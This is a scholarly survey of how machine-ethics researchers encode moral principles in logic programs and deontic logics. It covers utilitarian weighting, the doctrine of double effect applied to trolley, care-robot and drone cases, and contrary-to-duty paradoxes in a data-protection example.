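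The encoding of rule utilitarianism is much narrower than the theory. A rule utilitarian considers what would happen if people in general followed a rule, but the program adds up only the outcomes of the actions on the doctor's list. If Alpha were the only treatment, the total for "uncertain cures" would be −5 and the program would forbid Alpha. With Beta and Gamma on the list, the program permits it. If someone added a fourth uncertain cure that killed 21 more patients than it cured, the total would fall to −1 and the program would forbid all four, including Gamma.

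The verdict also depends on how the designer groups actions under rules. In the 2018 version, the doctor considers two rules, one against supporting animal testing and one against using experimental treatments. Alpha complies with the first because it has had no animal tests, and Beta and Gamma comply with the second because they have had clinical tests. The cures and deaths are the same as before, but Alpha is now the only action under its rule. That rule's total is −5, so the program forbids Alpha.

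The 2017 code also has a bug. It adds up the distinct totals that occur under a rule instead of adding up every action's total, so two actions with the same total count once. If three actions have totals of −5, −5 and +8, the code gets +3 and permits all three, when the correct sum is −2. The bug does not affect the result in the doctor's case, where no two totals are equal, and the 2018 code fixes it.

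### Verdicts that depend on how the facts are divided

In 2017, the 20 deaths under Alpha formed a single event with a weight of −20. The 2018 program divides the 100 patients into 20 groups of five and treats each group's death as a separate event, so the worst event under each treatment is the death of one group of five. The principle of least bad consequence, which had permitted only Alpha, now permits all three treatments, although the number of deaths under each is unchanged.

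Berreby and colleagues point this out and add a second version of the principle, which compares the total harm of each action and again permits only Alpha. They do not treat the version with separate events as a mistake, because it resembles the respectable idea of doing the best for whoever is worst off. But a programmer who splits one event into several for technical reasons may not realise that this is also a choice between two moral principles.

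The rights rule has a similar weakness. Suppose the doctor's list also included giving no treatment. If the programmer records this as an event in which 100 patients stay as they are, its right-to-life total is 100, and act utilitarianism ranks it above every treatment. If the programmer records no event, the total is 0 and Alpha ranks highest.

In the 2018 version, respecting a right is no longer enough to make an event good. Each right corresponds to a state of the person, such as being alive. Ending that state is bad, restoring it is good, and leaving it unchanged is neither. On this definition, the right-to-life totals for the three treatments would be −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism would still choose Alpha, but the benefits against costs principle would forbid all three treatments, which it permitted under the old definition.

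This version also counts a prevented harm as a good, which fixes the shortcoming that the trolley problem revealed in the 2017 framework. In this version's trolley case, five people are on the main track, two are on the side track and one onlooker is on the bridge. Pushing the onlooker saves five and kills one, for a total of +4, while throwing the switch saves five and kills two, for a total of +3. The principle of benefits against costs permits both actions, but act utilitarianism permits only the push.

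### Can one scale hold every value?

When every weight is 1, it is hard to see how much the weights can matter. In 2018 Berreby and colleagues added a second value, respect for the dead, which every transplant violates, and gave it the same weight as helpfulness. Gamma's total drops from +20 to −10, and act utilitarianism now permits only Beta. Beta and Gamma share a rule, and their joint total is now −5, so rule utilitarianism, which had permitted both, forbids everything, even though the facts about Beta have not changed.

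If respect for the dead has a weight of w, Gamma's total is 20 − 30w, which exceeds Beta's total of 5 when w is below one half. The program therefore recommends Gamma if its designer sets the weight at 0.4, but Beta if another designer sets it at 0.6. It is hard to imagine what evidence could settle which designer is right. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that assigning weights is not trivial and describe their method as an introduction to the many ways of doing it.

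Some critics object to using a common scale. Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023), in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*, imagine a doctor who can either save a patient's life or hand out chocolates. Saving the life is worth 10 points, and the pleasure of a chocolate is worth 1. If 11 patients each get a chocolate, handing them out scores 11 points and ranks above saving the life. Giving life a higher value only raises the number of chocolates needed to outweigh it.

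Their alternative is to rank the modalities and keep the totals for each one separate. Write x ≻ y if modality x is superior to modality y, and let a(x) be the total of action a on modality x. Action a is then ethically preferable to action b if and only if

- a(x) > b(x) for at least one modality x, and
- for every modality y, either a(y) ≥ b(y), or some modality z has z ≻ y and a(z) > b(z).

One action beats another if it is better in some respect and, wherever it is worse, it is also better in some superior respect. If life is superior to chocolate, the doctor must save the patient however many chocolates are on offer. Gervois and colleagues prove that this relation is asymmetric and transitive, so preferences cannot form a cycle. If the designer ranks no respect above another, the rule reduces to the Pareto principle, under which one action beats another only if it is better in some respect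 and worse in none.

The rule gives sensible results for the three treatments, Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Their totals for helpfulness are −5, +5 and +20, and their totals for respect for the dead are 0, 0 and −30. If helpfulness is superior, Gamma wins. If respect for the dead is superior, Beta wins, because it ties with Alpha on respect and does better on helpfulness. If neither is superior, Beta still beats Alpha, but neither Beta nor Gamma beats the other.

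A ranking is easier to defend than the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, but it makes superiority absolute, which Gervois and colleagues call a strong assumption. For someone who puts respect for the dead first, a single transplant would outweigh any number of cures.

### Moral judgement in the labels

Berreby and colleagues wanted to move "the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself". The solver does take over the tracing of consequences, the sums and the comparisons. This is what a person still has to supply for each principle, apart from the events and their causes:

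| Principle | Supplied by hand |
|---|---|
| Purely detrimental actions | Which events violate a right, or display a value or its opposite |
| Least bad consequence, benefits against costs, act utilitarianism | The same, plus the weights |
| Rule utilitarianism | The same, plus the rule that each action falls under |
| Code of conduct | Which events the code forbids |
| Kant's formula | Which events involve people, and what each action aims at |

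Much of the moral judgement enters through these entries. Berreby and colleagues criticised Pereira and Saptawijaya for writing "intentional killing" into the outcome of an action. Much the same criticism applies to `aim`, which also records a person's interpretation of an intention as a fact. Even the name of an event can determine the verdict. The 2017 ban covers events called `kill`, but such a ban would miss the deaths in the trolley program, where the event is called `crash`. The 2018 version therefore also bans causing any event that ends a life.

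Berreby and colleagues respond to doubts about the duty-based rules by saying that theirs is "just one of many possible translations" of the philosophical principles. This is a fair answer to the complaint that their Kantian rule misreads Kant, because anyone with a better rule can substitute it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about labels, because any translation of Kant's formula will need some account of what the agent is trying to do, and the framework cannot work that out.

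The modular design still has advantages over a verdict written in by hand. It spares the programmer from labelling each outcome, and it helps to locate disagreements. Two people may both accept act utilitarianism, yet one recommends Gamma and the other Alpha. With the modular design, they can discover that they agree about the medicine and differ only over whether an unharmed patient is a good outcome.

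Splitting the program into modules also saves time. Berreby and colleagues found that the doctor's case took 14 seconds as a single program and 1.8 seconds when the solver ran the modules one after another. The event trace took 1.6 of those seconds and the verdicts of all the principles together took only 0.16, so trying another principle on an existing trace takes almost no extra time.

The successor framework, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics*, specifies what information each principle needs beyond the factual description of events. This makes the labels easier to audit, because a reviewer knows which entries to check before trusting a verdict. Specifying this information would not have helped the programmer who split 20 deaths into four groups of five, because the programmer changed the factual description itself.

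## One principle in several formal languages: the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a rule for actions that have both a good effect and a bad one. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who remarked that an act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one. Several groups have programmed the doctrine in different formal languages, so it offers a way to compare what those languages can express. In its traditional form, it permits an action that meets four conditions:

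- *Act*: the action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- *Intention*: the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- *Means*: the bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- *Proportion*: the good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

A doctor who gives a dying patient a strong painkiller, knowing that it may shorten her life, can meet all four conditions. A doctor who kills the patient to end her pain fails the means condition, and many people would say he also fails the intention condition.

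### Reading intention off the causal trace

Berreby and colleagues write the doctrine as three prohibitions, given here in simplified form:

```
impermissible(dde1,A) :- action(A), bad(A).
impermissible(dde2,A) :- causes(A,E1), causes(E1,E2),
                         bad(E1), good(E2).
impermissible(dde3,A) :- impermissible(benefitsCosts,A).
```

An action is permissible under the doctrine if the program can derive none of these. The rule `dde1` encodes the act condition, and `dde3` encodes the proportion condition. The rule `dde2` covers both means and intention, because Berreby and colleagues treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it. The programmer therefore never enters an intention, and the solver instead looks for a bad event that leads to a good one.

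The doctor's treatments Beta and Gamma show the difference. The deaths under Beta lead to nothing further, so they are side effects, and the program permits Beta because its total helpfulness is positive. Gamma has a higher total, but many of its cures depend on organs from the patients it kills, so `dde2` forbids it.

This encoding ignores motive. A doctor who gave Beta because he wanted patients to die would produce the same causal trace and receive the same verdict. The rule also treats any good event further down the chain as something the agent aimed at. Suppose the good is the right to life and the programmer adds that each death leads to a funeral. The 2017 rules would label the funeral good because it violates nobody's right to life. The program would then forbid Beta, even though the doctor did not prescribe it to bring about funerals.

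The 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues returned "impermissible" for pushing the onlooker in the trolley case. The 2017 rules, which cannot represent prevention, would forbid both the push and the switch if the proportion rule worked as intended.

### A prohibition that never applies

The proportion rule, as printed in 2017, mistakenly refers to `benefitsCosts`, but the rule that weighs benefits against costs is called `benCosts`. No rule derives `impermissible(benefitsCosts,A)`, so `dde3` never applies.

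When the good is helpfulness, the printed rules would therefore permit Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. The published table lists Alpha as forbidden, and the rules give the same result once the name is corrected, so the error may be only in the printed text. The printed rules would also permit an action whose only effect was a death, unless someone had labelled the action itself bad.

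The program permits any action it cannot prove impermissible, so a misspelled prohibition has no effect, and there is no sign of an error. If the programmers had required a proof that the benefits outweigh the harms, the same mistake would have made every action impermissible, and they would have noticed at once.

### HERA: intentions as a list

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, make intention a separate input. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that checks ethical principles against a *causal agency model*:

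M = (A, C, F, I, u, W)

A is the set of actions and C the set of possible consequences. F contains an equation for each consequence that determines whether it is true, given the actions and other consequences. I lists what the agent intends by each action, u gives every action and consequence a value, and W contains the available options. The designer writes all six parts. Each intention list must include the action itself and be consistent, and any consequences in it must be ones that the action influences.

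A principle is a logical formula, and a program called a model checker tests whether it is true of an option. HERA finds causes with the but-for test, forcing one fact to be false to see whether the other becomes false too. An action *a* satisfies double effect if

1. u(a) ≥ 0;
2. every intended consequence c has u(c) ≥ 0;
3. some intended consequence c has u(c) > 0;
4. no consequence with a negative value causes one with a positive value; and
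5. the values of the consequences that *a* causes add up to more than zero.

In the trolley case, throwing the switch kills one person (−1) and saves five (+5), and the bystander intends only to save the five. If the one person had survived, the five would still be safe, so the death is not a means of saving them, and HERA permits the action.

The doctrine of double effect forbids a care robot from lying to the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). The robot intends only his health, and the total is positive. But he would not exercise without the false belief, so a bad consequence is the means to a good one, which the doctrine does not allow.

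In the remaining case, a boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard, which would save the other three. HERA permits throwing him overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that the man would have drowned anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. A further reason is that, in the model, his death does not cause the rescue. The boat floats because he is no longer on it, and it would float even if he survived by swimming.

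The footbridge case raises the same difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. The onlooker's body would stop the trolley even if he survived. HERA's formulas would permit the push if a designer assigned the negative value to his *death*, but would forbid it if the designer assigned that value to his *being hit*.

The means formula also applies however small the harm is. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar model for a smart home that controls the lights in a dark house during a fire. Having the lights on has a value of −1, and people being safe has a value of 10. If people need the lights to get out, the lights are a bad means to a good end, and a strict means condition forbids turning them on.

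HERA can also represent uncertainty about what is good. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot does not know whether people value cake or whether they value the deaths of three people. It considers four models, one for each combination, and gives each a probability of 0.25. Double effect permits baking in two of the models and killing in two, so the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that each action is permissible. After it sees people praise a cake and then punish a killing, its belief rises to 0.8 for baking and falls to 0.2 for killing. The designer still has to supply the causal equations and the intentions.

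### An operator for intention

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses intention in the logic itself. Its *deontic cognitive event calculus* extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ be true.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain why an ordinary predicate cannot adequately represent knowledge or intention. Suppose an investigator knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the investigator does not know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary first-order logic allows a prover to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the investigator does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each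 statement about knowledge or intention with a single opaque symbol before it calls an ordinary prover. They raise this problem as an objection to the logic programs of Berreby and colleagues, but those programs contain no statements about beliefs, so the objection would matter only if someone added them.

Their version of the doctrine requires the net good to exceed a positive threshold, γ. It also adds the condition that, if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that makes the action necessary. Testing this condition requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, and they leave it out of the formalisation.

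One way to test whether a harm is a means to a good effect is to remove from the background theory every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means to it. For example, a stone flying at a window is a means to breaking it, because without the stone the window stays whole.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two trolley cases, with two people on the main track, a value of −1 for each death and a threshold of 0.5. In one case the agent can switch the trolley to a side track where a third person stands, and in the other it can push a third person in front of the trolley. They entered an obligation to save the two people and the agent's belief that it has this obligation, and the prover derived an intention to save them. It could not derive an intention to kill the third person, so both actions satisfied the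 intention condition. Switching also satisfied the means condition, because the two people would survive even if nobody were on the side track. Pushing did not, because nothing would stop the trolley without the third person. Each simulation took about a second.

They also explain why a checker needs access to an agent's intentions. Imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a human, and both hit the dog. The cars have the same options and the same utility function, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. One cannot infer intentions from utilities alone, since most people value a million dollars highly without intending to win it. A system must therefore expose at least its intentions and prohibitions. A planner with an explicit goal can do this easily, but a black box could only report its own intentions,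 and the checker would have to trust the report.

### Comparing facts instead of adding numbers

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, formalize the doctrine without numerical weights. The designer divides facts into positive and negative ones and classifies each decision as good, neutral or bad. The designer also states which facts lead to which others, and which harms are proportional to which benefits. A decision is acceptable if it is not bad, none of its negative facts leads to a positive one, and its negative facts are proportional to its positive ones. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent never wishes for a bad outcome, so they don't need to represent intention.

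Their model accepts the switch and rejects the push. The push fails on two counts, since the designers classified it as bad and stated that the man's death leads to the survival of the five. Doing nothing is unacceptable in both cases because five deaths are not proportional to one life saved, so the agent has no acceptable decision in the footbridge case.

In *Embedded ethics* (2018), the same three researchers add a case about a military drone sent to destroy a missile launcher that threatens a munitions factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but leaves the factory exposed, or it can continue its mission and let the civilians be harmed. The designers classify both decisions as good.

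Whether the drone may continue depends on how one compares the mission's harms with its benefits. One criterion requires every harm to be proportional to at least one benefit. The other requires every benefit to have at least one harm proportional to it. The designers assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone intact, so the mission meets the first criterion and fails the second.

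Both criteria have odd results. Under the first, any number of harms can pass together as long as each is proportional to the same benefit. Under the second, the mission would pass if it saved only the factory, but it fails because it also saves the drone. Adding a harm can even make an action pass the second test. In the earlier paper, Sam steals a candy, and guilt is a harm proportional to that benefit but punishment is not. The theft would fail if Sam faced only punishment, but it passes if he also feels guilt.

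The drone may not sacrifice itself under either criterion, because its destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues question this result, since one might expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes an amended doctrine that allows a bad effect as a means if the agent knows that the bad effects are confined to itself. This might not help the drone, whose loss also endangers the factory. The exception also requires a first-person belief, because a drone might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7. The 2019 paper sketches a proof algorithm for a simpler calculus that cannot yet express such beliefs.

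### Where the encodings disagree

| | Berreby and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Bonnemains and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by hand | Events and effects, good and bad labels, weights | Causal equations, values, intentions | Event rules, values, obligations, beliefs, threshold | Positive and negative facts, type of decision, causal links, proportional pairs |
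| Intention | Same as using something as a means | Listed for each action | Derived from an obligation | Assumed never to be bad |
| A harm is a means if | A causal chain leads from it to a good event | The good would not occur without the harm | The good would not occur without the people or things involved in the harm | The designer states that it leads to the good |
| Proportion | Total not below zero | Total above zero | Total above a positive threshold | Harms and benefits compared in pairs |
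| Permitted | Beta; Alpha if the good is the right to life | Switch; throwing the man from the boat | Switch | Switch; the drone's mission under one criterion |
| Forbidden | Gamma; Alpha if the good is helpfulness; push (2015 version) | Lying to Mr Smith | Push | Push; doing nothing in both trolley cases; the drone's self-sacrifice |

The verdicts all agree on throwing the switch but differ on doing nothing. Bonnemains and colleagues judge doing nothing by the five deaths that follow. In HERA's models, it has no direct consequences. Lindner and colleagues list it as "not applicable" in their table, but their text calls it permissible in the trolley and lying cases. Read literally, their formulas require a total above zero, so doing nothing would fail with a total of zero.

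The formalizations also disagree about a drug that makes a patient sick for a day and then cures her. Berreby and colleagues' rules treat the sickness as a side effect because it does not lead to the cure. HERA does too, because she would recover even if she had not felt sick. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition requires removing every statement that mentions the patient. The cure then no longer follows, so the sickness counts as a means and the drug fails the test. In medicine, the harm and the benefit usually involve the same patient, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when both involve the same object.

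The encodings also differ when an action's good and bad effects are equal. If an action saves one person but kills another as a side effect, and both lives have equal weight, the effects sum to zero. Berreby and colleagues' proportion rule permits the action if prevented deaths are counted, while HERA's formula forbids it, as does any positive threshold.

### Choosing a reading

Part of this variation comes from ambiguity about whether an agent intends the means it uses. Berreby and colleagues assume that it does. In HERA and the deontic cognitive event calculus, an agent can use a harm as a means without intending it, so both need a separate condition to forbid such use.

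*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a definition of intention that could replace a hand-written list. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If telling Mr Smith the truth somehow also gave him the false belief, he would exercise, and the truth would serve the robot as well as the lie. The robot therefore intended the false belief, even though HERA's list leaves it out. In the trolley case, if doing nothing also killed the man on the side track, it would still be worse than diverting the trolley, because the five would die. The bystander therefore did not intend the man's death. The definition supports the view that agents intend their means, but applying it requires a model of what the agent believes and prefers.

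None of these programs settles the ambiguity, because each only applies the reading its designers chose. Formalising the doctrine did reveal choices that the traditional wording hides, such as whether the harm on the footbridge is the death or the collision. It also makes it easy to see that all four versions judge an action without checking whether a less harmful one would achieve the same good. Beta would remain permissible even if the doctor had a drug that cured just as many patients and killed nobody. The condition that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left out, which requires the action to be unavoidable, might have covered this.

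Evidence about human judgement could help choose between readings. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took their two cases from a study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, who gave people 19 trolley problems and found that their answers fitted the doctrine. However, quite different definitions of a means can distinguish the switch case from the push case. The study's third scenario is a harder test. In that scenario, throwing the switch uses a harm as a means, but according to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, most philosophers consider it permissible, and empirical studies have found that people do too. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for such cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their formalisation also covers that doctrine, but they did not simulate the third scenario, and their means condition appears to forbid the action.

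## Logics of obligation and violated duties

The programs described so far attach a label such as `impermissible` to each action. The solver treats this label as an ordinary predicate, like "red" or "heavy", and has no built-in rules for how obligations behave. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) point out in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* that first-order logic cannot derive "you are permitted to submit the assignment" from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" without an added axiom that connects the two words.

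A *deontic logic* builds such connections into the meaning of "ought". The many deontic logics differ most on what follows when someone has broken a rule. An autonomous system needs an answer because it will have to act after its own violations and those of others.

### Standard deontic logic

In standard deontic logic, O*p* means that it ought to be the case that *p*. Permission is the *dual* of obligation: P*p* is short for ¬O¬*p*, so an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. The logic adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

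```
K:  O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
D:  ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)
```

Standard deontic logic has a rule that if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p* ("*p* is obligatory"). By axiom K, if *p* is obligatory and it is obligatory that *p* implies *q*, then *q* is obligatory. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations by preventing *p* and not-*p* from both being obligatory. D also implies that a student who is obliged to submit an assignment is permitted to submit it, since an action is permitted when not doing it isn't obligatory.

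The usual semantics assigns a set of acceptable worlds to each possible world, and O*p* is true if *p* holds in all of them. D then requires each set to contain at least one world.

This logic has difficulty with *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply because someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as the duty to apologise to a friend you have hurt. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to discuss the problem, in 1963.

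### Peter's data and the killing of Mary

Benzmüller and colleagues found a case of this in European data protection law. The law requires a company to process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay. Benzmüller and colleagues add a norm from outside the regulation, a customer agreement that obliges the company to keep the data if it processed them lawfully. They then suppose that the company unlawfully processed the data of a European called Peter.

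In simplified form, their encoding in standard deontic logic is:

```
lawfulness norm:   O lawful
erasure norm:      ¬lawful → O erase
keeping norm:      O(lawful → ¬erase)
fact:              ¬lawful
```

The contradiction takes five steps:

```
1.  O erase                  from the fact and the erasure norm
2.  O lawful → O ¬erase      from the keeping norm, by K
3.  O ¬erase                 from 2 and the lawfulness norm
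4.  O erase ∧ O ¬erase       from 1 and 3
5.  contradiction            from 4, by D
```

Step 1 uses *factual detachment*, which derives an unconditional obligation from a conditional norm and a fact. Steps 2 and 3 use *deontic detachment*, which derives an obligation from a conditional norm and another obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces Chisholm's original puzzle to the same two inferences.

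Because a contradiction entails every sentence, it now follows that someone ought to kill Mary, and a theorem prover confirmed this. Mary has nothing to do with the data, and Benzmüller and colleagues included her only to test for absurd conclusions.

Giving up D, which may appeal to those who think that genuine moral dilemmas exist, removes the contradiction but not the obligation to kill Mary. The formula `erase → (¬erase → killMary)` is a theorem of propositional logic, so it is also obligatory. Applying K twice, with `O erase` and `O ¬erase`, gives `O killMary`. The published proof of this obligation does not use D.

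### Moving the conditional

The erasure norm has its condition outside the operator O, whereas the keeping norm has its condition inside. This looks like an accident of drafting that one could easily repair, but the alternatives have problems too:

| Erasure norm | Keeping norm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬lawful → O erase | O(lawful → ¬erase) | Contradiction |
| O(¬lawful → erase) | O(lawful → ¬erase) | Consistent, but the erasure norm is redundant and no duty to erase follows |
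| ¬lawful → O erase | lawful → O ¬erase | Consistent, but the keeping norm is redundant |
| O(¬lawful → erase) | lawful → O ¬erase | Consistent, but both norms are redundant |

Suppose the condition of the erasure norm moves inside O, giving `O(¬lawful → erase)`. If lawful processing is obligatory, so is anything it entails, including "lawful or erased", which is equivalent to `¬lawful → erase`. The erasure norm therefore follows from the lawfulness norm and adds nothing to it. By the same reasoning, "if the processing is unlawful, publish the data" is obligatory too. The system also can no longer derive a duty to erase from the violation.

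If both conditions are outside O, the keeping norm follows from the fact of the violation, because a conditional with a false condition is always true. This matters less when the norm covers many people's data, since it still governs the data that the company processed lawfully. A system that only had to decide whether to erase Peter's data would get the right answer. But standard deontic logic also combines the obligations into `O(lawful ∧ erase)`, which means that in every acceptable world the company has processed Peter's data lawfully and then erased them, in breach of the agreement. Philosophers call this kind of result the *pragmatic oddity*. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's promise example, you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for breaking it.

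### System E: the best of the remaining worlds

System E, due to the philosopher Lennart Åqvist, makes the condition part of the operator. The formula O(ψ/φ) means that ψ is obligatory given φ. Its models rank possible worlds by a *betterness relation* ⪰, where s ⪰ t means that s is at least as good as t. The best φ-worlds are

opt(φ) = { s : φ holds in s, and s ⪰ t for every t in which φ holds }

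and O(ψ/φ) is true if and only if ψ holds in every world in opt(φ). An unconditional obligation is an obligation given ⊤, a statement that is always true.

Three worlds are enough to model Peter's case. From best to worst, they are:

- w1: the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them.
- w2: it processes them unlawfully and erases them.
- w3: it processes them unlawfully and keeps them.

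All three norms are true in this model:

| Norm | Worlds that meet the condition | Best of these | What holds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(lawful/⊤) | w1, w2, w3 | w1 | Lawful |
| O(erase/¬lawful) | w2, w3 | w2 | Erased |
| O(¬erase/lawful) | w1 | w1 | Kept |

If w3 is the actual world, the company has broken the law and still has the data, so the norms are consistent with the violation. If nobody kills Mary in any of the three worlds, there is no obligation to kill her, either unconditionally or given the violation. Benzmüller and colleagues ran the example in system E and confirmed both points with a model finder.

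Unlike an ordinary conditional, an obligation in system E can lapse when its condition becomes more specific. In this model, the company ought to keep the data because it does so in w1, but if the data were processed unlawfully, it ought to erase them. The two obligations do not contradict each other because they concern different sets of worlds.

### What system E gives up

System E does not support factual detachment, which is the inference from a conditional obligation and its condition to an unconditional obligation. In w3 the processing is unlawful and O(erase/¬lawful) is true, but O(erase/⊤) is false because the company keeps the data in the best world overall. If an engineer leaves out the violation, the answer is no when they ask whether the company should erase Peter's data and yes when they ask whether it should keep them. To derive the duty to erase, the engineer has to ask what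 the company should do given that it processed the data unlawfully. Benzmüller and colleagues used standard deontic logic to test whether the company should erase the data, but their published test of system E omits this question.

James Forrester's "gentle murder" paradox, which Parent and van der Torre (2017) discuss in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, is a good reason to give up detachment. Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently, and he does kill him. By factual detachment, Smith ought to kill Jones gently. Combined with the duty not to kill him, this becomes an obligation to kill gently without killing, which is impossible. Peter's case does not illustrate this danger, because lawful processing and erasure are compatible.

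Without detachment, the query must include every relevant fact. Suppose the company stores Peter's data in Dublin. O(erase/¬lawful) does not by itself imply that the company should erase the data given unlawful processing *and* storage in Dublin. The implication becomes available if the betterness relation is transitive, since this formula is then valid:

(O(ψ/φ) ∧ ¬O(¬ξ/φ)) → O(ψ/φ ∧ ξ)

An obligation still holds when a fact ξ is added to its original condition if that condition does not make it obligatory that ξ be false. The reasoner therefore has to establish that unlawful processing creates no duty to avoid storage in Dublin, but rulebooks rarely list everything they do not forbid.

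The definition of "best" can make everything obligatory. Suppose the company could also anonymise the data, and the designer does not rank this against erasing them. Neither world is at least as good as every other unlawful world, so opt(¬lawful) is empty. Every statement holds in all members of an empty set, so given the violation, even killing Mary is obligatory. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) also implements a version based on *maximal* worlds, those that no other φ-world is better than. On that version, the company must erase or anonymise the data. Alternatively, the designer can avoid the problem by ranking every pair of worlds, if the ranking has no cycles and there are finitely many worlds.

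System E also has the axiom O(φ/φ), which makes unlawful processing obligatory given unlawful processing. Some logicians regard this as a harmless borderline case, but Parent and van der Torre object that it hides violations. A driver who speeds is still obliged to obey the speed limit. In the three-world model, however, O(lawful/¬lawful) is false, so a query that assumes the violation does not return the duty that the company violated.

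### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones restore a limited form of detachment by distinguishing two kinds of unconditional obligation. An *ideal* obligation concerns what should have happened, and an *actual* one concerns what should happen now, given what people have done or decided.

Their logic has two corresponding kinds of possibility. The *actual versions* of a world are those still open given what the agents have decided, and the *potential versions* are those that would be open if they had decided otherwise. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) states three conditions: every world has at least one actual version, every actual version is also a potential version, and every world is a potential version of itself. A statement is *actually fixed* if it holds in all actual versions.

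Given O(B/A), the rule for actual obligations is:

```
if   A is actually fixed, and
     B and ¬B are both still actually possible,
then B is actually obligatory.
```

The rule for ideal obligations is the same, with "potentially" in place of "actually". Because both B and ¬B must be possible, a duty ends once fulfilling it becomes impossible or unavoidable. For instance, the company no longer has an actual obligation to erase data that are irretrievably gone.

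In Peter's case, the unlawful processing is actually fixed, but the company can still erase or keep the data, so it has an actual obligation to erase them. It could have processed the data lawfully and kept them, so its ideal obligation is to do that. The two obligations do not conflict because the logic represents them with different operators.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear whether actual or ideal obligations are supposed to guide action. Nobody can satisfy both in Peter's case. The natural design for a machine, which is to follow actual obligations and use ideal ones to record violations, would let it escape a duty by deciding to violate it, because decisions help fix what is actually possible. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday and then decide not to. Breaking the promise is now actually fixed, so you have an actual obligation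 to apologise but no longer one to help.

### The objection by Kjos-Hanssen

The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found a more basic flaw. Carmo and Jones use a function that specifies which propositions are obligatory in each context, and they impose conditions on it. Three of them matter here:

- *Relevance*: only the part of a proposition that overlaps with the context affects whether it is obligatory there.
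- *Widening*: if Y is obligatory in context X, then "Y, or else not X" is obligatory in any wider context.
- *Narrowing*: an obligation stays in force in a narrower context as long as it is still possible to fulfil it there.

Each looks reasonable. In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020), Kjos-Hanssen proves that together they make almost anything obligatory after a violation. Applied to Peter's data, the proof runs as follows:

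```
1.  Overall, "lawful" is obligatory.
2.  Given "lawful, or Mary lives", "lawful" is obligatory.      narrowing
3.  Overall, "lawful, or Mary is killed" is obligatory.         widening
4.  Given "unlawful", "lawful, or Mary is killed"
    is obligatory.                                              narrowing
5.  Given "unlawful", "Mary is killed" is obligatory.           relevance
```

Step 3 follows because "lawful, or Mary lives" is false only in worlds where the processing is unlawful and someone kills Mary. The detachment rule then makes killing her an actual obligation, provided that killing her and sparing her are both possible. The same proof with "the company keeps the data" in place of Mary's death produces an actual obligation to keep them. The company again has a duty to erase the data and a duty to keep them, the conflict the logic was meant to remove.

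A query might not expose this flaw, because the proof requires a world in which the processing is unlawful and someone kills Mary. If the designer has not guaranteed that such a world exists, a model finder can produce a model without one and report that the obligation to kill her does not follow.

System E avoids the problem because step 4 fails. "Lawful, or Mary is killed" holds in w1, the best world overall, but not in w2, the best unlawful world. When the context narrows, E preserves an obligation only if it holds in the best remaining worlds, even if someone could still fulfil it. Kjos-Hanssen's proposed repair also starts with a function that selects the ideal worlds in each context, and he notes that this function induces a preference ordering.

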